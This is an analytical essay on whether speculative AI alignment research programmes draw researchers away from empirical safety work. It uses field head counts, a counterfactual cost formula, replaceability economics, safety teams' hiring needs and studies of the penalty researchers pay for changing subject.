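# Do speculative alignment programmes take researchers away from empirical AI safety work?

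## The charge, the reply and the research programmes in dispute

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when those systems are more capable than people. Most alignment researchers now run experiments on existing AI models. A small minority works on mathematics, philosophy, brain science or formal proof, in programmes that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if one of them succeeded. Critics object that these programmes take scarce researchers whom the experimental work urgently needs. Defenders answer that somebody drawn to decision theory or brain circuitry would not otherwise be testing language models, or would do it badly. Much of the dispute is therefore factual and concerns where these researchers would go if the speculative programmes did not exist.

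### The research programmes

Empirical safety work means experiments on existing AI models. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for training methods that make them behave better, and study their internal workings, a field called interpretability. Many people call this work "prosaic" alignment, a word that goes back to Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, recounts in *What just happened?* (2026) that Christiano used "prosaic AGI" for an artificial general intelligence that engineers might build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If advanced AI arrives that way, findings from experiments on today's models should apply to it, at least in part.

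A speculative agenda is a research programme that is unlikely to succeed but would bring a large benefit if it did. It is usually far from current engineering practice. Four kinds come up most often in this dispute.

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agents and reasoning are, with results meant to hold for any future AI design. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) lists decision theory, bounded rationality (how an agent with limited computing power should reason) and embedded agency (how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself) among the field's topics. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), researchers hope to prove what conditions any aligned system must satisfy and what is impossible, then use those results to design safe architectures.

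Researchers use learning theory to study why training produces the neural network it does. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, starts from the observation that networks with identical architectures can differ greatly after training, with some memorising their data and others generalising. In one branch, singular learning theory, researchers track the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the region of nearly-as-good parameter settings around a solution shrinks as the tolerated error gets smaller. A low value indicates a simpler solution. Researchers hope such measurements will show when in training a dangerous disposition forms.

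Neuroscience approaches start from the human brain, a working example of a mind that comes to care about others. Steven Byrnes, the main researcher on "brain-like AGI safety", thinks that hardwired circuits produce part of our social and moral instincts. He wants to find out how those circuits work and adapt some of them for a future AI's reward signals.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. In the "guaranteed-safe AI" programme, an AI system would produce code or a control policy, along with a quantitative guarantee that this output meets a safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world. The guarantee is only as reliable as that model. In one version, a gatekeeper sits between users and an AI that is not fully trusted, and lets through only actions that come with a proof.

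Some speculative programmes are hard to separate from empirical work. Timaeus, the best-known group in singular learning theory, studies the training of real networks, and Arb Research classifies the group's work as interpretability.

### The charge

Critics rarely write the argument out in full. To reach its conclusion it needs five premises:

1. People who can do good alignment research are scarce.
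2. Speculative agendas recruit some of them.
3. Without those agendas, these recruits would do empirical safety work.
4. They would do it well.
5. That empirical work is worth more than the speculative work they do now.

The charge depends on the assumption that recruits to speculative programmes would otherwise have done empirical safety work, and done it well. If a recruit to agent foundations would otherwise have become a professor of logic, empirical safety has lost nobody. If the same person would have taken a job at an AI company making models more powerful, the speculative programme may have done some good by hiring them. If they would have run safety experiments, but poorly, the loss is small.

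A 2023 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman AI, supplied material for the first and last premises. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, and counted about seven on the OpenAI team that dealt with what he saw as the central problem, how to supervise systems whose output people can no longer judge. He complained that many of the 300 were doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". He doubted Christiano's attempt to explain neural networks through a formal theory of heuristic arguments, arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often from crude tricks that happened to work. He was even more doubtful about decision theory.

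Aschenbrenner wrote that he was glad all of the work was happening, and he proposed bringing in excellent machine-learning researchers from outside rather than asking theorists to change jobs. He also criticised empirical work. He was sceptical that interpretability would deliver in time, and he expected the training methods then in use at AI companies to fail on superhuman systems.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, came closer to the charge in a forum discussion in 2022. She expected experiments to account for the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover, by either hours worked or credit deserved. She also found that, among people who shared her view of the problem, work went better when they ran experiments than when they did theory. The charge depends on this kind of judgement about the value of moving a researcher from theory to experiments,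 but hers rests on her impression of the researchers she knew. She made an exception for Christiano's theoretical work and disclosed that he is her husband.

Cotra's condition about sharing her view of the problem matters because she thought much empirical safety work was less useful than it could be, partly because the people doing it concentrated on difficulties she considered peripheral. An experimental team might therefore need a theorist who has thought hard about how advanced AI could go wrong. But a theorist who sees the danger differently from her might choose the wrong experiments.

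It is easy to confuse the complaint that an agenda is unpromising with the complaint that it takes people from something better. The first is common in print, and critics make it about empirical work as readily as about theory. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that years of effort to reverse-engineer neural networks had failed to give insight into how AI systems behave, and they blamed a flawed founding assumption. Far more people work on mechanistic interpretability than on agent foundations. If unpromising work wastes talent, empirical programmes can waste it as well as theoretical ones.

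No prominent author of 2025 or 2026 seems to have argued at length for the second complaint, that theoretical programmes divert people who would otherwise do experiments. Readers mostly infer it from the older criticisms by adding the two premises about what the recruits would otherwise do and how well they would do it. Theorists have complained of the reverse. In an online dispute over whether mainstream alignment research is worthless, one participant warned that the dominance of empirical work was making it harder for foundational research to attract talent and money. Both sides may be competing for some of the same people, but neither has shown how many.

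### The reply

David Manheim, who works on policy for catastrophic risks, published a short defence of mathematical safety research in 2023. Most of it addresses whether empirical work is worth more than theory. He argues that foundational research identified problems that machine-learning researchers took up years later. He also argues that nobody knows how long it will take to build human-level AI, and that slow work is more likely to succeed if it takes decades. Even if present methods suffice for AI systems at about the human level, he expects them to fail for systems far beyond it, so he thinks somebody should be preparing the theory now. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* adds that AI systems might one day finish a theory that people had only half developed.

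Manheim concedes to the critics that if the likely contributors to mathematical safety research "were all just as well suited" to deep-learning safety research, their skills might be better used there. He makes a similar concession about money, if work on language models were badly short of it. He then rejects both conditions: "Neither of these is the case."

He cites no survey of theorists, no record of people who tried to switch, and no comparison of how they performed, though in 2023 there may have been little to cite. His claim that not all contributors are equally suited to experiments is also too weak to support his conclusion. It would be true even if nine theorists in ten could switch without loss and the tenth could not, and in that case the charge would be largely right. He needs to show that most recruits to speculative programmes would either do no empirical safety work or do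 it much less well.

Manheim's remark about suitability counts mainly against the premise that recruits would do empirical work well. It also gives some reason to doubt that they would do such work at all, since people tend to avoid jobs that suit them badly, and employers tend not to hire them for those jobs. It does not address the claims that good researchers are scarce and that speculative agendas recruit some of them. Manheim does not want a wholesale shift towards theory either, and calls it foolish to short-change efforts that are critical to the coming decade.

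A more aggressive defence attacks the assumption that empirical safety work is safe. One participant in Cotra's discussion said that over the previous five years such work had mainly produced more powerful AI, with almost no progress on alignment outside the study of models' internals. Ngo develops the history in *What just happened?*. His chief example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed the method for language models. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI also used the method in ChatGPT, whose success drew many billions of dollars into AI.

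If that account is right, the best work a theorist would otherwise have done could be less valuable than critics assume, or even harmful. Ngo does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. Christiano disputes the central example, because he thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on good sample dialogues. A method that helped to sell chatbots may also still have been worth having for safety. The history shows that the value of empirical safety work varies a great deal from project to project, so a single estimate cannot cover all of it.

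Theoretical work may also make AI more powerful. Manheim ranks mathematical research among the safety work least likely to do so. One reader who largely agreed with him replied that ideas in agent foundations often felt uncomfortably close to recipes for better planning systems, and that he had kept several of his own private for over a year.

### How many people are involved

Stephen McAleese's September 2025 analysis is the most detailed recent head count. He estimated about 620 full-time-equivalent staff at active organisations doing technical AI safety work, up from about 300 in his 2022 estimate, and fitted a growth rate of 21% a year. He used an AI research tool to help search the web for safety organisations and estimated each one's staff from its website.

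McAleese's list has about 120 people working on interpretability and 100 on evaluating models, but only eight on agent foundations, spread over three small groups. Christiano's former centre for theoretical research has four people, "provably safe AI" has one, and brain-like AI has only Byrnes. Together that is 14 people, or about 2% of the field. Including Timaeus, which McAleese counts under interpretability, would add eight more. The total excludes the ten people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for many years the best-known home of agent foundations, because McAleese lists its technical work as closed in 2024.

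These figures are rough. One organisation appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, objected that the group had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The list also omits academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation. Arb Research instead estimated staff for each agenda from public papers and posts, spending about two hours on each.

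| Kind of work | Entry in the survey | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Goal preservation in self-modifying agents | 1–10 |
| | Natural abstractions (how minds form concepts) | 1–10 |
| | Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 3 |
| Learning theory of neural networks | Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | 10–50 |
| Neuroscience-based | Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 |
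| | Human inductive biases | 4 |
| Formal verification | Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 |
| Empirical | Training models towards better behaviour | more than 500 |
| | Testing models' capabilities | more than 100 |
| | Sparse coding, one branch of interpretability | 50–100 |

The speculative rows add up to between 30 and about 180 people, and the survey gives no figure for agent foundations as a whole. Formal verification accounts for most of that range. McAleese's list counts only one person at ARIA, the British research funder that backs much of this work, so it misses the teams that ARIA funds elsewhere. The figure of more than 500 for training depends just as much on who is counted, because it includes staff at AI companies whose work on model behaviour is also ordinary product development.

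By McAleese's count, moving every speculative researcher, including those at Timaeus, into experimental work would enlarge the rest of the field by less than 4%. At the top of Arb Research's ranges, the move would be large enough to matter, but only if nearly all of those researchers were able and willing to switch.

Published papers show a similar imbalance. An automated classification of papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences between 2019 and mid-2026 found 2,328 on AI safety, including 657 on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations. The ratio overstates the gap, since theorists often publish on forums instead of submitting to these conferences. The same data are relevant to whether safety researchers are scarce. Safety papers grew from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and of the 954 from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a traceable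 link to a safety organisation or safety funder. Most of the recent growth in empirical safety research has come from people that lists of safety organisations leave out.

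## How to calculate what a long-shot programme costs empirical work

Few people work on speculative agendas, but we can't tell from that how much empirical safety work loses when one more person joins them. The opportunity cost of recruiting someone is the value of what they would otherwise have done.

*Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals*, an essay addressed to employers, calculates the good added by hiring someone as X − Y, where X is the good they would do in the job and Y is the good they would do elsewhere. One of its examples is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some of the institute's researchers would otherwise have worked on relatively unimportant mathematics in academia, so nearly all the good they did at the institute was a gain. Others cared a great deal about improving the world and would have found something useful to do anyway, so the good they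 would have done elsewhere has to be subtracted.

### The calculation for one recruit

Y depends on whether the recruit would have done empirical safety work, how good they would have been at it, and whether somebody else would have done it in their place. The table shows a symbol for each factor and its values for two invented recruits, a mathematician who has never trained a neural network and a machine-learning engineer who likes theory.

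| Symbol | Meaning | Mathematician | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | Chance that the recruit would otherwise do empirical safety work | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| r | Value of their empirical work, relative to a typical hire's | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| k | Share of the loss that the next candidate makes good | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| E | Value of a typical year of empirical safety work | | |
| S | Expected value of the recruit's year on the long shot | | |
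| c | Chance that they would otherwise do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful | 0 | 0 |
| h | Harm done by a year of capabilities work | | |

Recruiting the person for a year does more good than it costs if

S + c·h > d·r·(1 − k)·E

The right-hand side is the expected loss to empirical work. A typical hire produces E in a year. This person would have produced r·E if they had done empirical work, and the probability of that is d. Another candidate makes up a share k of the loss, leaving 1 − k. The left-hand side is the value of the speculative work plus any harm avoided by keeping the person out of capabilities work.

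For the mathematician, the loss to empirical work is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × E = 0.06E, or about three weeks of a typical hire's time. For the engineer, it is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × E = 0.648E, or nearly eight months.

A programme can therefore justify hiring the mathematician even if it is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a year's work has a one in a hundred chance of producing a usable result, and is otherwise worthless. To make up for the empirical work lost, the result would have to be worth six typical years of empirical work if the programme hires the mathematician, and about 65 if it hires the engineer.

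Empirical work loses 10.8 times as much when the engineer joins the programme as when the mathematician does. The difference in d accounts for a factor of 4, r for 1.8 and k for 1.5. Two people could agree that a year on the long shot is worth a tenth of a typical empirical year and still disagree about the programme, because one is thinking of the mathematician and the other of the engineer. With numbers like these, they disagree mostly about d and r.

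That conclusion depends on k being fairly low in both cases. If the next candidate made up for 90% of the lost work, the net loss from recruiting the engineer would fall to 0.072E, hardly more than for the mathematician, and it would matter much less where recruits would otherwise have gone.

### Replaceability

The idea behind k comes from a debate about how to choose an ethical career. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagined a graduate called Sophie who could work for a charity in a poor country and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned the job down, someone else would take it and might save nine. Her taking the job would then save one extra life a week, and k would be 0.9.

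MacAskill, a philosopher, argued that many graduates would do more good by earning a high salary and giving much of it away. The nine lives were an illustration. When he later put rough numbers on the whole argument, he assumed that half the benefit of a charity worker's job would happen anyway, and he acknowledged in a footnote that replacement can be much more complicated.

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours spread the replaceability argument and then partly withdrew it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), co-founder Benjamin Todd gave three reasons for caution. An employer who loses a candidate may find nobody else suitable at the same salary, the candidate who gets an offer may be much better than the runner-up, and a runner-up who isn't needed can do something else useful. Todd apologised to readers whom the simpler version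 might have discouraged from taking jobs at high-impact organisations.

He was trying to persuade people that their work in good jobs mattered. His first two reasons help the critics when applied to speculative agendas, because empirical work loses more when the researcher diverted from it is hard to replace. The critics' premise that good alignment researchers are scarce is largely a claim that k in the formula is low.

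Whether an employer finds anyone else depends on the labour market. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability* uses the textbook model of supply and demand to estimate how many extra jobs result when one more person is willing to do them. The newcomer pushes wages down slightly, so employers hire a little more, while some other workers leave for better pay. The number of extra jobs is e_d / (e_s + e_d), where e_d and e_s measure how strongly employers and workers respond to a change in wages. This number lies between zero and one, and is one half if both sides respond equally.

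When one more person joins a profession with a fixed number of training places, the profession gains nobody. For charities, 80,000 Hours guessed that each person who joins adds between 0.5 and 1 job, because people who want charity work will accept slightly lower pay. The figure may be close to 1 for very specialised employers, who hire everyone who meets their standard and would hire more if they could find them. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, calls this "threshold hiring" and points out that even under ordinary supply and demand, a worker is not fully replaceable.

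If the workers are equally good, k is one minus the number of extra jobs, so it would be about 0.5 in the even case and close to zero under threshold hiring. These are reasoned guesses, since economists have rarely measured how a particular occupation responds to wages, and nobody seems to have done it for AI safety. In the podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd guessed that this effect halves a typical worker's impact. But he also said that anyone with enough skill could usually get a job in technical AI safety, which would put k well below 0.5 for the people critics most want to move, at least in 2020.

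#### How much better the best candidate is

Robert Wiblin tested Todd's second reason by simulating pools of applicants in a spreadsheet. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019) reports that the result depends on how ability is distributed. If it follows a normal distribution, like height, the gap between the two best applicants shrinks as more people apply and levels off at around 0.3 standard deviations. If it follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of exceptional performers, the gap grows with the number of applicants, so more competition can make the winner harder to replace.

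Wiblin measured the gap in absolute output, whereas k is a share. In the simplest log-normal case, ability is e raised to a standard normal variable. If the gap is 0.3 on the underlying scale, the runner-up still produces about 74% as much as the winner (k ≈ 0.74). The loss is large because the winner produces many times what a typical hire does, which the formula represents as a high r. Losing someone with r = 5 and k = 0.74 who would certainly have done empirical work would reduce that work by 1.3E, twice as much as losing the engineer.

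*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of AI safety hiring. When exceptional candidates are rare and only moderately better than the rest, the gain from hiring a successful applicant instead of the person they displace is about what an average applicant would produce, no matter how many people apply. When a few candidates are vastly better, the gain grows with the number of applicants. There are no available data on applicants' quality and success rates to show which case applies.

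Wiblin was unsure which distribution fits real jobs. He suspected that people differ greatly in how well they do academic research, but warned that citation counts and similar measures probably exaggerate the differences. People who would be bad at a job seldom apply, which narrows the range. Employers also misjudge candidates, and when he added such errors to the model, the gap between applicants shrank. The loss is also smaller when an employer hires many people at once. In his log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two, so a laboratory that hires ten people in a round loses little if the tenth chooses decision theory instead and the eleventh takes the job.

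#### The chain of vacancies

The person who replaces a worker usually leaves a job of their own, which somebody else then fills, and so on. Todd (2012) called this the "Iteration Effect" in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, a thesis on replaceability. A "Simple Analysis" compares a worker only with their replacement, whereas a full analysis has to add up the effects at every step of the chain.

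Suppose a theorist who would have contributed one unit of value a year to an interpretability team goes elsewhere, and the team hires someone who contributes 0.8. The simple analysis counts only this team and gives k = 0.8. But the new hire used to test models for dangerous abilities, work worth 0.5 a year, and her replacement there, hired from a bank, contributes 0.4. The total loss is then 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so k is 0.7. If nobody replaces her, the loss is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and k is 0.3.

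The damage depends more on where the chain ends than on how long it is. It is small if the last person to move comes from a job with no bearing on AI safety, but considerable if a safety team is left with an unfilled position. In the podcast conversation, Arden Koehler imagined a field with only a hundred good openings. An extra qualified person would have nowhere useful to go in that field, so a theorist who stayed away would leave room for somebody else. If managers have openings they cannot fill, the theorist's absence leaves a position empty.

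#### Replacement on the other side of the formula

Harm from capabilities work needs the same correction. MacAskill argued that if Sophie turned down an engineering job at a petrochemical company, another engineer would take it, so she would do harm only if the company emitted more carbon dioxide with her than with the other engineer. So h should include only the harm that remains after accounting for replacement. Todd replied in 2015 that half of a large harm is still a large harm. Even a modest h can matter when the loss to empirical work is small. If the mathematician had a one in ten chance of joining a capabilities team, and would do net harm of 0.6E a year there, keeping them out would offset the whole 0.06E loss even if the speculative work were worthless.

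The right value of S depends on who is deciding. A funder deciding whether a programme should exist can count each recruit's full contribution, because nobody would do that work without the programme. If another theorist would take the place a student is offered, the student should count only the difference between their own contribution and that theorist's when deciding whether to accept.

### Why an extra year is worth less than an average year

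E is the marginal value of a year of empirical safety work, meaning the value of the one extra year that a theorist would add by switching. E is easy to overestimate if we use the average value instead, which is everything the field has achieved divided by the years people spent on it. The marginal value is usually lower because the field has already started on many of its best projects.

Todd explained the difference with doctors. Britain had about 100,000 of them, and they already treated the most serious cases. An additional doctor would mostly treat less urgent cases, and so would do far less good than the average doctor.

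A puzzle about hiring in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, may have a similar explanation. According to *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…*, leaders of its organisations said in 2017 and 2018 that they would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Yet these organisations were hiring slowly and turning away applicants who looked qualified. The leaders may have overstated the figures. They were also valuing people they had already chosen and trained, and the next applicant could be worth much less to them.

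Diminishing returns also mean that E falls as the field grows, other things being equal. Suppose that total progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many people make twice as much progress. An extra researcher then adds half as much as the average one. By the figures in McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the technical AI safety field roughly doubled in size between 2022 and 2025. Under the square-root assumption, that growth cut E by 29%. E halved if we make the harsher assumption that each doubling of the field adds the same amount of progress. Measured in the E of 2022, the engineer's 0.648E loss to empirical work would have fallen to 0.46 under the first assumption and 0.32 under the second.

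Nobody has measured the true curve, and returns do not always diminish. Todd noted that a small organisation may gain more from each new person at first, because people can specialise, but that these gains eventually fall as it grows. Each new generation of AI models also makes new experiments possible, and if dangerous systems are close, an extra year of testing could be worth more now than when the field was half the size. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by the founder of a safety organisation, accepts that growth might lower the average quality of researchers but expects it to increase the field's total impact. Both can be true, since a below-average recruit still adds something.

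Diminishing returns apply to S as well. Someone who joins agent foundations is less likely to duplicate a colleague's work than someone who joins interpretability, where far more people work. But a field can be small because its promising ideas have already failed, in which case one more person may add very little.

### Hard cases

A recruit who would otherwise have left research altogether has d = 0. Empirical work loses none of their time, so any positive S is enough. The exception is a recruit who would stop donating to empirical work. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* gives the example of a senior software engineer who donates about a tenth of her income to effective charities and would stop while she tried to change careers. If someone like her had been funding safety experiments, empirical work would lose those donations when she moved into decision theory, and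 the formula does not include that loss.

Someone who would have founded an empirical team is at the other extreme. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that good founders multiply the work of others, so r could be far above 1. Replacement is also unlikely, because if they don't start the organisation, there is no vacancy for someone else to fill. With r = 5 and k = 0.1, recruiting someone who had a one-in-five chance of founding a team would reduce empirical work by 0.9E, as much as recruiting fifteen of the mathematicians. One person could therefore make a programme's effect on empirical work large, even if its typical recruit has little effect.

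An estimate shouldn't credit a founder with everything the team produces, since many of its members would have done useful work elsewhere. A different objection, from a commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders*, is that the central examples of founders in AI safety are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. All three companies build frontier AI systems. Someone with a high chance of founding an important safety organisation may also have a high chance of speeding up AI development, so the estimate would have to include a large c·h as well as a large r.

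A recruit who attracts others has to be assessed together with them. Suppose the mathematician is well known and attracts three people to the programme. Two would otherwise have left research. The third would certainly have stayed on an empirical team, with the engineer's values for r and k, so empirical work loses 0.81E. Adding the mathematician's 0.06E brings the loss to 0.87E, and the four people's work must be worth at least 0.22E each on average to justify it. If all three had come from outside empirical work, the loss would be only the mathematician's 0.06E, and an average of 0.015E each would be enough.

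### From one recruit to a whole programme, and what is missing

Multiplying a programme's average d by its average r can give the wrong answer, because the people most likely to do empirical work are often the ones who would be good at it. For example, a programme might have two recruits who would certainly have done empirical work, with r = 0.9, and eight who would never have done it and would have been poor at it, with r = 0.4. The averages are d = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the same as the mathematician's, so with k = 0.4 the estimated loss is 0.06E per person. The actual loss is 0.108E, almost twice as much. Studies of scientists who change fields can help to estimate r, but the estimate should cover only the recruits who would otherwise have done empirical work.

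The formula also covers only one year. A graduate who spends that year on singular learning theory may be better prepared for experiments afterwards, while one who spends it on decision theory may find it harder to get an empirical job. A choice at 24 can affect decades of work, so the one-year loss of 0.06E could be too low or too high as an estimate of the eventual loss.

It also doesn't allow for the two kinds of work helping each other. If a theorist persuades an empirical team to drop a peripheral problem of the kind Cotra complained about, the team's work that year becomes more valuable, and that gain belongs in S. E would be negative for any empirical project that did more harm than good by speeding up AI, so drawing a researcher away from it would be a benefit.

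Besides a recruit's own time, a programme uses money, the attention of experienced staff and sometimes computing power. If a senior empirical researcher gave up one day a week to supervise the mathematician, and nobody made up the lost time, empirical work would lose at least 0.2E from the supervision alone, more than three times the loss from the mathematician's own year.

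## Whether theorists and other specialists could do empirical safety work well

A theorist might turn down an experimental job they would do well, which lowers d in the formula, or take one and do it badly, which lowers r. To estimate r, the value of a recruit's empirical work relative to a typical hire's, we need to know what the jobs require and how well researchers perform after changing subject.

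### Comparative advantage

Defenders of speculative programmes often argue that theorists are better suited to theory. This may be true even of a theorist who would be an excellent experimenter, because she may still have a comparative advantage in theory. That means she is better suited to theory than to experiments relative to other people, whether or not she is the best at either. Suppose a field has two researchers, Ana and Ben, and each can spend the year on one task.

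| | Experiments in a year | Theoretical results in a year | Experiments given up for each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Ana is better than Ben at both experiments and theory. But the field gives up two experiments for each theoretical result she produces and five for each one he produces, so if the field wants any theory, it should come from Ana.

Whether the field should want any theory depends on how much a theoretical result is worth. If it is worth as much as one experiment, Ana and Ben should both run experiments, for a total value of 11. Moving Ana to theory would cut the total to 8. If a result is worth three experiments, Ana should do theory and Ben should run experiments, for a total of 14. The total would be 11 if both ran experiments and 12 if both did theory. Ben should do theory as well only if a result is worth more than five experiments.

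A high r is therefore compatible with Manheim's remark that potential theorists are not all equally suited to deep-learning research. If Ben is a typical hire, Ana's r is 1.2, and empirical work loses more than a typical hire's year of work when she chooses theory. Critics would be right about the size of that loss, but she should still choose theory if each of her theoretical results is worth more than two experiments.

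### What empirical safety teams look for

The best evidence on what these jobs require comes from MATS, a programme in which early-career researchers work with experienced mentors. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 31 experts, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, and sorts researchers into three types. Connectors have original ideas that link theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects or communicating the work.

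Safety teams at the leading AI companies most wanted experienced iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Nearly all jobs there also required very strong software engineering, since many developers would struggle in such large codebases. Small organisations wanted iterators too, because the founder was usually a connector pursuing a particular idea, who had little use for a second connector with a different one. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff prioritised amplifiers. Academics valued connectors more than the companies did, but they too needed iterators most. Some 18 months later, on the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd, a co-author of the study who had briefly been a physicist, described amplifiers as the low-hanging fruit of field-building.

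A pure mathematician does not fit any of these types well. Even connectors, as yams and colleagues describe them, can usually design and run experiments. Nearly all iterators had already proved themselves outside AI safety, often as fast-working engineers in industry or academia. So people do move successfully into empirical safety work from other fields, but mostly from jobs that require similar skills.

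Iterators from outside the field could still need six months or more of further training. Someone who produces nothing during those six months and then works at the level of a typical hire has an average r of 0.75 over two years and 0.9 over five. A mathematician who has never trained a neural network would probably need longer, though nobody seems to have measured how much longer.

The study also suggests that some aspiring theorists would not have got an empirical job. Many inexperienced connectors were applying to training programmes, but few organisations wanted to hire them. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. Empirical teams lose little if a speculative programme recruits these people. They could lose more if it recruits experienced connectors, since most organisations would make an exception for someone with a strong record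 of useful ideas.

MATS held another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical teams still preferred iterators, but most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experimental work. Employers also found it hard to hire people with "research taste", the ability to pick promising projects and give them a sensible scope without constant guidance. Coding agents could make up for some of theorists' weakness in programming. Some theorists may already have research taste, but a theorist with excellent taste in mathematical problems may still choose poor experiments.

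Senior researchers who could supervise others were the scarcest, so organisations preferred recruits who needed little supervision. This preference puts anyone changing subject at a disadvantage. The most persuasive evidence about a candidate was a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who had worked with them. Even a capable theorist may have trouble getting one if all their collaborators are theorists.

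These interviews show what employers think they need, and employers can be wrong. MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up. To estimate r directly, we would need to compare how well theorists and engineers performed after safety teams hired them, which neither round of interviews did.

### How researchers perform after changing subject

The largest study of what happens when scientists change subject appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far each new paper departed from its author's recent work. They counted how often the paper cited each journal, then did the same for everything the author had published in the previous three years. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the two counts for journal j, the size of the pivot is

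1 − Σaⱼbⱼ / (√Σaⱼ² × √Σbⱼ²)

The pivot is 0 if an author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if there is no overlap. For example, an author who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally has a pivot of 0.5. For a paper with several authors, the researchers averaged the authors' pivots.

Three scientists who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scale. One, who had already worked on a related coronavirus, had a pivot of 0.18. Another, who moved from vaccines for other viruses to a COVID-19 vaccine, had a pivot of 0.51. The third, who moved from studying crime data and the mathematics of spreading processes to forecasting the pandemic, had a pivot of 0.95.

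Hill and colleagues applied the measure to 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. They called a paper a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. This fall in impact is the pivot penalty. Nearly all preprints with the smallest pivots also became published papers within five years, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest did.

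Differences between researchers explain part of the penalty, but not all of it. Weaker researchers might change subject more often, so the study also compared papers by the same person. Among papers from 2010, going from a pivot of 0 to 1 was associated with a fall in the chance of a hit of 7.8 percentage points across everyone's papers, and 5.3 points within one person's own work. In another sample, of authors who had published several papers in the same field and journal, the fall shrank from 7.5 points to 4.1 when comparing papers by the same author, and to 3.1 when those papers were also in the same journal.

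#### The retraction test

Researchers may change subject when they run out of good ideas, and their papers might then have done badly anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed scientists away from their subject. They took 13,455 retracted papers and found people who had cited one before its retraction but had not helped write it. These people had a reason to change direction because work they relied on had turned out to be unsound. The study compared them with researchers who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

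Scientists who had cited the retracted paper more than once increased their average pivot by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. If changing subject caused the whole fall, a pivot from 0 to 1 would lower the chance of a hit by about 19 percentage points, more than twice the ordinary estimate.

A retraction could also hurt these scientists in other ways, for example by wasting months of their work. A smaller test of the same kind gives some reason to suspect this. In 2015, psychologists reported that they had failed to replicate 64 of 100 studies. Researchers who had repeatedly cited one of the failed studies increased their pivots by only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. If the pivots alone had caused that fall, a pivot from 0 to 1 would cut the chance of a hit by more than 100 points, which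 is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, with only 843 affected authors, but part of the fall may have come from the failed replication itself rather than the change of subject.

#### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic resembled the situation that critics of speculative alignment describe, with an urgent problem, few specialists and many capable scientists working on other things. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 from 2020. These papers had had little time to gather citations, so the team judged each one by the share of its journal's papers that had become hits between 2000 and 2019.

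COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals than other papers with the same pivot size. But their authors had usually moved further from their earlier work, and the pivot penalty offset most of this advantage. Their teams were also larger, with 1.5 more co-authors than normal for their fields, and included unusually many new collaborators. Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with higher impact, but the pivot penalty remained.

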